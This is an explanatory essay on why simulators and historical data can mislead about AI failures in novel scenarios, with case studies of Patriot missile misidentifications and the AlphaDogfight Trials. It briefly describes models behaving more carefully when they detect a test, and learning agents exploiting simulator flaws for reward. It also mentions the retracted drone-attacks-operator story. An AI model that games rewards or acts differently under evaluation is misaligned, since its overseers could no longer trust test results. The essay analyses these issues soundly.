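# Why simulators and historical data can miss how AI systems fail in new situations

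## What a simulator or a record of the past can say about failure

Developers and regulators judge AI systems mostly by how they perform in simulators and on historical data. A simulator is a computer model of a system's surroundings, such as a virtual city for a self-driving car, in which the system can run without real consequences. Historical data are records of past events, such as patient files, driving logs, and decades of weather observations. Developers use them to train or test a system, or to build a simulator. Both simulators and historical data give only indirect evidence of how a system behaves in the real world, which is what people care about.

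The difficulty lies with novel scenarios, those that appeared neither in the simulator nor in the historical data used to train and test the system. A scenario here is one concrete course of events that a system may meet, including the surroundings, the other actors and the timing. Engineers were asking whether good results on familiar scenarios are much evidence of how a system will perform in novel ones long before modern machine learning, and a fair amount of the answer is arithmetic.

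### Why developers test on substitutes

Real failures are rare, costly and dangerous to provoke. A carmaker can't wait for children to run into the road to find out how its software responds. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests on public roads expose other people to the failures testers are looking for. A simulator lets engineers repeat a hazardous moment as often as they like, cheaply and on many computers at once. After a software update, some of the old evidence may no longer hold, and it is much easier to rerun a simulation than to repeat a year of driving.

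Historical data already exist and include real outcomes, such as which of a hospital's patients fell ill. But they cover only what happened and what somebody wrote down. They also don't react to a system's decisions. When engineers replay a recorded drive to a car's software, the other cars do what they did that day, whatever the software decides. In a simulator, a decision to brake can change what happens next.

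Armed forces have an especially strong reason to use substitutes, since they can't start a war to test equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, listed virtual environments and simulations among the things the service needed to build. But it also concluded from Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, that models need retraining as conditions in the field change in ways nobody anticipated.

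### How much a clean record proves

Another option is to test the finished system in the real world and count the failures. Suppose the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability F. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If none of the trials fail, the usual 95% upper bound on F is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small, the bound is about 3/n.

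This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report that a new operation has caused no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls the approximation very accurate when n is large.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003 at 95% confidence, or about one failure in 3,300 trials. A system that handles a million cases a day could fail almost 300 times a day and still be within that bound. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use. Real tests often break these conditions. For example, 10,000 drives down one motorway in sunny weather repeat much the same conditions,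 so they are far from 10,000 independent trials of driving.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that its death rate is no worse than the rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Google's fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

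The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20%, assuming that it matches the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Road testing can give an answer much sooner for injuries and crashes, because they are more common than deaths. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would be enough for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock wanted simulation and other methods to make up for what road testing can't show, but they warned that some uncertainty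 would remain even then.

A December 2025 post on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The post makes the objection on behalf of researchers who had reworked the calculation. It argues that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so there is some confidence before the first test mile, and the question is how much the driving adds to it. This reasoning is more realistic, but it doesn't justify strong claims. The post's author concedes that confidence after a spell of safe driving depends heavily on how much there was before. That earlier confidence often comes from simulators and historical data.

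The requirements for aircraft are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. A flight-control program that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers should expect to wait around 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli were writing about hand-written code, but their calculation depends only on inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network.

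They also considered two shortcuts. In the first, engineers find and fix bugs, then project the falling failure rate forward until it reaches the target. By this projection, one program from an earlier experiment would have needed 23 bugs removed, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. In the second, separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions are assumed to fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the teams tend to make the same mistakes, the real rate might be 10⁻⁷, and a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers would then underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300. When Knight and Leveson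 ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions did fail together far more often than independence predicts.

Other specialists in software reliability reached a similar view. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judged that the reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

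### Four ways an estimate goes wrong

The rule of three treats all trials alike. In practice a system breezes through most scenarios and struggles in a few, so it helps to split the failure rate up. Let p(s) be the share of cases in real use that follow scenario s, and f(s) the probability that the system fails in that scenario. The true failure rate is

F = Σ p(s) × f(s),

where the sum runs over every scenario that the system can meet.

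A test produces an estimate of the same form, E = Σ q(s) × g(s), where q(s) is the share of scenario s in the test and g(s) is the failure rate that testers observe there. The sum covers only the test's support, which is the set of scenarios to which the simulator or dataset gives nonzero probability. A third quantity, h(s), is the rate at which the system would fail in the simulated version of s if it behaved exactly as it does in use. It distinguishes the effect of a faulty simulator from the effect of a system that acts differently under test. The difference F − E has four parts.

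| Error | Contribution to F − E | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenarios | Σ p(s) f(s), outside the support | A kind of road vehicle that did not exist when the developers built the simulator |
| Wrong frequencies | Σ [p(s) − q(s)] f(s), inside the support | Night driving makes up 1% of the test and 20% of real use |
| Wrong simulated outcomes | Σ q(s) [f(s) − h(s)], inside the support | Simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real ones |
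| Different behaviour under test | Σ q(s) [h(s) − g(s)], inside the support | A model picks up signs of a test and acts more carefully |

More runs don't reduce any of these errors, only the sampling error, which is the random scatter of E around the value the simulator would give after infinitely many runs. The errors inside the support can also have opposite signs and cancel. A simulator with too little night driving and unrealistically poor brakes might give the right total by luck, but the total would be wrong as soon as either condition changed.

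Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the training or test data and the mix in use. It includes both wrong frequencies and scenarios missing from the test entirely. An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system should work, such as dry roads in daylight. By declaring one, a developer removes scenarios from the sum and makes F smaller, but only if a person or a mechanism actually stops the system when it starts to rain. Evaluation awareness means that a model identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not, and it is one cause of different behaviour under test.

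A worked example shows how lopsided the sum can be. The numbers are invented.

| Class of scenario | p | f | p × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 |
| Rare but known | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.00000099 |
| Novel | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.000012 |

Novel scenarios make up one case in 10,000 and cause more than four-fifths of the failures. Suppose the developers have a simulator that is perfect except that it lacks these scenarios. Its estimate will settle at about 2 failures per million cases, a sixth of the true rate of 12 per million, however many runs they make. With 100 million runs, they would count around 200 failures and could publish a 95% interval from 1.7 to 2.3 failures per million, far below the true rate.

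In 10,000 unbiased real-world trials, on average one will involve a novel scenario, and there is an 89% chance that the system gets through all of them without failing. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate. That bound is 25 times the true rate, but it is correct, unlike the simulator's more precise answer.

The other errors can be similarly serious. If customers start using the system somewhere new, the rare but known scenarios might rise from about 1% of cases to about 10%. The combined failure rate from ordinary and known rare scenarios would then rise from 2 to nearly 11 per million, even though the system itself has not changed.

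Developers can't work out how large a safety margin to add for the unknown, because in real life nobody can fill in the novel row of the table. They can partly get around this if they can recognise a novel case. They can fix the support, collect fresh cases from real use, and count how many fall outside it. If none of 30,000 independent cases does, the rule of three puts the share of novel scenarios below about 0.0001, and novel scenarios can't add more than that to the failure rate even if the system fails in every one of them. For the system in the table, this ceiling would still be eight times the true rate, and it would hold only while the mix of cases in real use stayed the same.

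### Realistic and predictive are different things

People often defend a simulator as realistic, a word that can refer to several different ideas. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding real one. Fidelity is how accurately the simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real world, such as the look of rain on a camera lens. Predictive validity is how well test results agree with results in use, and high fidelity doesn't guarantee it. A simulator that renders rain accurately but gets friction wrong is useless for predicting skids. One with crude graphics but correct braking distances might predict them quite well, at least for a car that relies on radar instead of cameras. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving, warn that making a simulator more lifelike does not by itself show that a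 car would pass and fail the same tests on a real road.

Fidelity mostly concerns whether simulated outcomes are right in the situations the simulator can produce. It has no bearing on whether those situations occur at the right frequencies or on which situations the simulator leaves out.

A simulated test can give the wrong result in two ways: false confidence, when the system passes a test it would fail in reality, and a false alarm, when it fails a test it would pass in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence puts people at risk. It is also harder to catch, because engineers investigate failures and tend to leave passes alone. A team that follows up every simulated crash on a test track will gradually eliminate its false alarms but may never look at a case of false confidence.

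External validation and stress tests both aim to widen the evidence. External validation tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it, such as another hospital's patients. It can reveal that the original data misrepresented how often scenarios occur or left some out, but the new data are still records of the past. A stress test uses scenarios chosen because they are likely to cause failure, rather than because they are typical. The results give information about f(s) for those scenarios, but calculating an overall failure rate also requires p(s). Importance sampling, for example, oversamples dangerous scenarios and then uses p(s) to correct for the oversampling.

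### Equal test scores, different systems

In machine learning, f(s) for novel scenarios is not only unknown but can also depend on which model training happens to produce. The same training process can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but have different values of f(s) everywhere else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a process underspecified because the data and the training goal don't determine which of these models it produces, so the result depends on an arbitrary detail.

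D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts are enough to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. Growth is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 1.2 and D is 1, so the early curves look the same. But in the model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When they fitted the model to early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. This was a best case, because the same model had generated the data, so its equations were exactly right.

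They then looked for the same effect in practical systems. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The fifty models performed nearly the same on the standard test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's rank on the ordinary test did little to predict its rank on the corrupted images, so picking the top scorer would not have helped. The effect was smaller on photographs of everyday objects in odd positions and settings, where the spread was only about twice that of the ordinary test.

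The medical examples are closer to real use, and their results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting weights, had similar accuracy on images from the kinds of camera in the training data. Their accuracy varied more on images from a new kind of camera, and the smaller number of those images could not easily explain the difference. A similar test of skin-condition models across skin types gave weaker evidence. Chance could account for the extra variation for most skin types, and the researchers treated the one apparent exception as exploratory.

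Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading pattern in the data. A well-known skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Those marks predicted cancer in the training images, so one would expect a retrained copy to have the same flaw. With underspecification, the flaw varies from copy to copy, so developers can look for it by training several copies and comparing them on stress tests. For the same reason, a good stress-test result applies only to the model tested, not to others trained the same way. In the invented example above, the figure of 0.1 for novel scenarios would hold for a single training run. Another run with the same test score might fail in 1% of them, or in half, which would make its true failure rate 3 or 52 per million.

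Later work suggests that the problem persists, though it is worse in some areas than others. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers comparing two models usually leave out the variation between seeds, and so need stronger evidence than they think before calling one better. The findings for language models are somewhat more encouraging. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the predictions of identically built models drift apart during training. The larger models moved back towards agreement in the later stages, but the smaller ones never did. The models also converged faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones.

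## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system, in service since the early 1980s, that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its software sorts the objects on its radar into classes, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In 1991 and 2003 it used rules written by engineers, not a model trained on data. Its mistakes did not depend on random seeds, and batteries with the same software had the same faults.

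Writers on military AI still cite Patriot because armies have used its automatic mode in war. In that mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls it one of the first American battlefield systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. The AI Incident Database lists one of the shootdowns described below as *Incident 445*, though the entry wrongly assigns Patriot to the Navy.

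### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to how the battery's software handled time.

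When the radar picked up something that resembled a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. It then searched a limited area around that point, called the range gate. It treated an object inside the gate as a Scud and ignored anything outside it. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count to seconds with 24-bit arithmetic. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error grew with the count until someone restarted the system.

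| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot can't track a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50% or more, which takes about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

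Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours at a time. They built it for Europe, where it would move often to avoid detection and face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. The limit of a few hours' running time was in effect part of its operational design domain, but nothing in the system enforced it. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

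The Army knew about the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. However, they assumed that other users didn't run their systems that long, and never worked out from the data when Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so 20% after eight hours means 50% after 20. On 21 February, officials warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

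A test that left the system on for a day or two and then simulated a Scud would have exposed the fault, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war. By mid-February, though, the Army could have calculated the effect of a long run from the Israeli data with one multiplication, without another test. Officials were wrong about how soldiers were using the system, and they could have found out by asking them.

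### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it seems to have done that well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success in nine engagements with Iraqi missiles. But Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

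The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals. The software judged objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge. The criteria were very broad because engineers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield.

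The Tornado also did not answer the battery's IFF challenge. The British inquiry thought that the aircraft's IFF had most likely lost power, and that the cockpit instruments might not have shown the fault. The battery could check only the encrypted form of IFF, because nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. They saw what appeared to be a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

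The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts it at under ten seconds. A minute is long enough for a crew to at least question a classification, but in ten seconds they can do little except accept it.

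After a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado, a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had changed Patriot's rules and that there was no danger of another such accident, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's account, one of two accounts of how this happened. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the two batteries were the same kind of system and could make the same error, so their agreement was weaker evidence than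 it seemed.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile on the screen. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired. The officer in charge at the battalion now ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor reached the place where the missile should have been, its seeker detected the F/A-18.

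If Central Command is right, flying friendly jets past several linked batteries might have reproduced the error. If Hawley is right, a test would have needed to combine the interference, the automatic mode, the standby arrangement and an ambiguous order. The standby arrangement was a precaution against another accident, but it helped create the conditions for this one. It was at most ten days old, so no test before the war would have included it.

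### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board thought the large number of friendly flights was part of the explanation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, and there were around 60 Patriot fire units in the region. This made millions of observations of friendly aircraft possible, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

If each of the 60 units had one chance to misclassify each of the 41,000 sorties, there would have been 2.46 million chances for error. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three errors on average, with about a 9% chance of none. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 million error-free trials to rule out a rate that high. But keeping the chance of any error during the war down to 5% would require a rate below about one in 48 million, and testers would need roughly 144 million error-free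 trials to show that.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of Patriot's real error rate, because most flights never came near most of the units, and a single flight could pass the same radar more than once. The errors also weren't independent. An aircraft with a broken IFF descending towards a battery is in far more danger than average, so testers could learn more from a few hundred such flights than from a million ordinary ones.

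The mix of friendly and enemy objects had also changed. The Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators who had learned to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack, but the Board judged it a poor match for Iraq. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in much more crowded air, where objects were easier to confuse. When the Army first introduced Patriot, it told units in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

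The mix of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft can greatly change the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft, even if the software is no worse at telling the two apart. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. In a hypothetical war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, if Patriot engaged every missile and shot down friendly aircraft at that same rate, it would be expected to make 1,000 correct engagements and hit 0.05 friendly aircraft. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units in Iraq, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A simulation of the hypothetical war could therefore show almost every shot to be correct and still be a very poor guide to Iraq, because it would have the wrong frequencies of missiles and friendly aircraft.

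### What earlier tests had shown

Testers had already seen Patriot engage friendly aircraft many times, so the failure in 2003 was only partly a failure to predict a rare error that appeared only after enough flights.

A few weeks after the shootdowns, UPI listed several earlier warnings. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, with radio and IFF (identification friend or foe) jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly fighters that strayed into their zones. With IFF restored, they "fired on" 6%. In August 1993, the military tested air defences in crowded airspace, and the National Research Council later called the results "disturbing" because so many of the simulated losses were to friendly fire.

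Researchers had a possible remedy. In a simulation presented in 1995, friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected paths did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90 seconds. If crews waited 60 seconds before firing, friendly-fire losses fell by 86% and no additional enemy aircraft got through. That delay might have saved the Tornado, but a crew who believed a missile would hit them within a minute could hardly have waited that long. The simulation was about telling friendly from enemy aircraft, whereas in 2003 Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles.

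Operational tests and training exercises had given more direct evidence of what went wrong. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests, with soldiers at the controls, had shown that Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify objects. Developers didn't fully correct this when they upgraded the software, and nobody changed training or battle procedures to account for it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but it never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board said that many training exercises had already shown how poorly IFF worked, and that the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

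Hawley had also warned the Army about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode, in an unpublished paper he wrote in 1992. In *Patriot Wars* he recalls that a specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This deserves some caution, since it is his own account of his foresight. He thinks specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error that people and automation will make together, but very poor at predicting when and how often those errors will happen.

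The earlier tests had much the same limit. Green Flag was in effect a stress test, so its 50% and 6% figures don't show how often such conditions would arise in Iraq. Nobody could have predicted from them that there would be two shootdowns. But the Army didn't need that prediction to narrow the missile criteria or to teach crews that the classification might be wrong. Better tests might have exposed the sequence that led to the F/A-18's loss, but the Army already had results showing that the system misclassified aircraft, and it failed to act on them.

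### Why crews trusted the system

The warnings had so little effect partly because of the 1991 war. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds encouraged the Army to trust it. But the evidence for that success was weak. According to UPI, the Pentagon first claimed 41 hits on 42 Scuds, then lowered its estimates to 70% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. Government auditors put the figure nearer 9%, and Ted Postol, an MIT professor, thought it was close to zero.

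Patriot had also hit no friendly aircraft in 1991, but UPI reports that crews could then fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. The stricter rule can't fully explain the clean record, because it would still have allowed the shot at the Tornado, which the crew fired in self-defence.

Hawley found that the culture of Patriot units emphasised reacting "quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of set drills, and crews who did well in them believed they were ready for combat. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. After 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience and training. The Army's own inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

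Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. As engineers automated more of the work, the operators became supervisors who had to notice when the computer was wrong, and people are bad at that when it is nearly always right. The general who asked for the study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. If he is right, testers who assume an alert operator will catch the software's errors will overstate how safe the whole system is.

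Reducing automation also has drawbacks. Hawley accepts that people couldn't cope with a large missile attack if they had to approve every step. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

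The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and the training to match. In an unclassified extract from its full report, quoted by Hawley, it asked for simulations that would let crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An instructor has to invent each surprise, so this training can't cover everything that might happen in a war. But it gets crews used to the idea that the screen may be wrong, which would help with the Tornado's broken IFF as much as with a false track. It would also show commanders which crews never question the screen. Hawley doubts that simulators can fully prepare people for extreme situations.

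### Tests of the corrected system

The Army then developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems from Iraq. It tested the software with soldiers after a training period that ran from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. Organisers rewrote some of the test events to suit crews who weren't ready for them. But the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with crews and training.

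Hawley points out that when crews are poorly trained, nobody can tell whether a mistake in a test came from the software or the crew. This is a serious problem for judging the software alone, but less of one for predicting what would happen in a war, since units in the field would have had much the same training. A test with unusually well-prepared crews would be misleading for that prediction.

The test also couldn't fully recreate the crowded sky of 2003. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Army had only one of the simulators that feed artificial targets to a real battery, but needed two to test a whole battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Army later acquired a second for the test of the next version, 6.5. In that test, DOT&E found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. DOT&E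 also couldn't determine how well the whole system performed against aircraft, cruise missiles or drones, because the project office hadn't run the simulations needed to work out how lethal the interceptors were against them.

Version 7 did better against some threats and worse against others. DOT&E considered the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous tests.

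Some things did improve. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each engagement without the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby. Crews also now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to check the software's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews met something they hadn't trained for. The results of the next major test, of version 8, are in a classified DOT&E report from April 2018, so the public can't tell whether that has changed.

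## AI fighter pilots, from simulator to real aircraft

Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written. The AI pilots that the US military began testing in 2019 mostly learned by trial and error in a simulator, and some of their successors have since flown a real fighter jet. They are useful for comparing simulated and real performance, although the military has published few results from the flights.

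DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to find out whether pilots could come to trust software in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The programme's first contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended in August 2020 with an AI system beating an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights.

### Five wins out of five

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran for DARPA. Eight teams, including a university institute and Lockheed Martin, each entered an agent, meaning a program that controls an aircraft. The agents flew a simulated F-16 built on JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls.

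The winner was Falco, from the small company Heron Systems. Heron trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they turn out well. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest, says Falco trained for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents had struggled just to fly. Nine months later, Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16–4 in the final and then beat "Banger", an instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

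Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

Five wins are weak evidence even about fights in the simulator. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, we can be 95% confident only that Falco would beat Banger in more than about 55% of such fights, because an agent with a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win all five about 5% of the time. The fights also weren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because Banger could change his tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. In the last fight, Banger descended towards the minimum permitted altitude. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had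 since trained Falco to avoid breaking it.

### Simplifications that helped the agents

At every moment, the agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and didn't feel the acceleration of hard turns, which would have made a real fight harder for him but not for the software.

The agents also didn't have a gun. Instead, an aircraft did damage only while its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the direction its nose was pointing. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second as (3000 − d)/2500, where d is the distance in feet. Ammunition was unlimited, damage was immediate, and the agents didn't have to decide when to fire. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that data for learning when to fire would have been very sparse.

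Together, these simplifications favoured precise aim. At a distance of 1,000 feet, one degree corresponds to about 17 feet. An agent that misjudged its opponent's position by more than that could point its nose exactly where it intended and still miss. Falco never had to deal with such errors because it had perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Falco had this information in every fight, so it is impossible to tell from the score how much of its advantage came from it.

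Falco's main tactic was to attack its opponent head-on, veering away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots from nearly head-on. The simulation did not enforce these limits, and the ACE programme's manager said both aircraft "routinely" broke them in the fights against Banger. Banger thought the training rules had put him at a disadvantage by giving him habits that the agent could exploit.

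Lockheed's training method shows how an agent can learn to attack head-on. Its agent switched between three smaller programs, each trained with its own rewards. One learned to get behind the opponent and lost points for coming too close while doing so. The other two earned points for pointing at the opponent from any direction. They lost points for flying too low or being in the opponent's cone, but not for nearly colliding. They learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

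The safety rules exist partly to prevent training accidents, so breaking them isn't necessarily a mistake in war. Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy. But the distance rule also protects pilots in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck their own engine. In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so no agent had to fly through the debris.

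Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors matter more than they would in an ordinary test. Engineers who test a finished system in a flawed simulator encounter the flaws only as often as their scenarios involve them. A learning agent, however, repeats whatever earns the most reward, and a tactic that works only because of a flaw may earn a lot. Training can therefore push the agent towards scenarios where the simulated failure rate, h(s), is far below the real one, f(s), and the agent will try to steer real fights towards them too. The colonel behind a widely shared 2023 story about an Air Force drone attacking its operator in a simulation later said that he had misspoken about a thought experiment and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, so the story is not an example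 of this problem.

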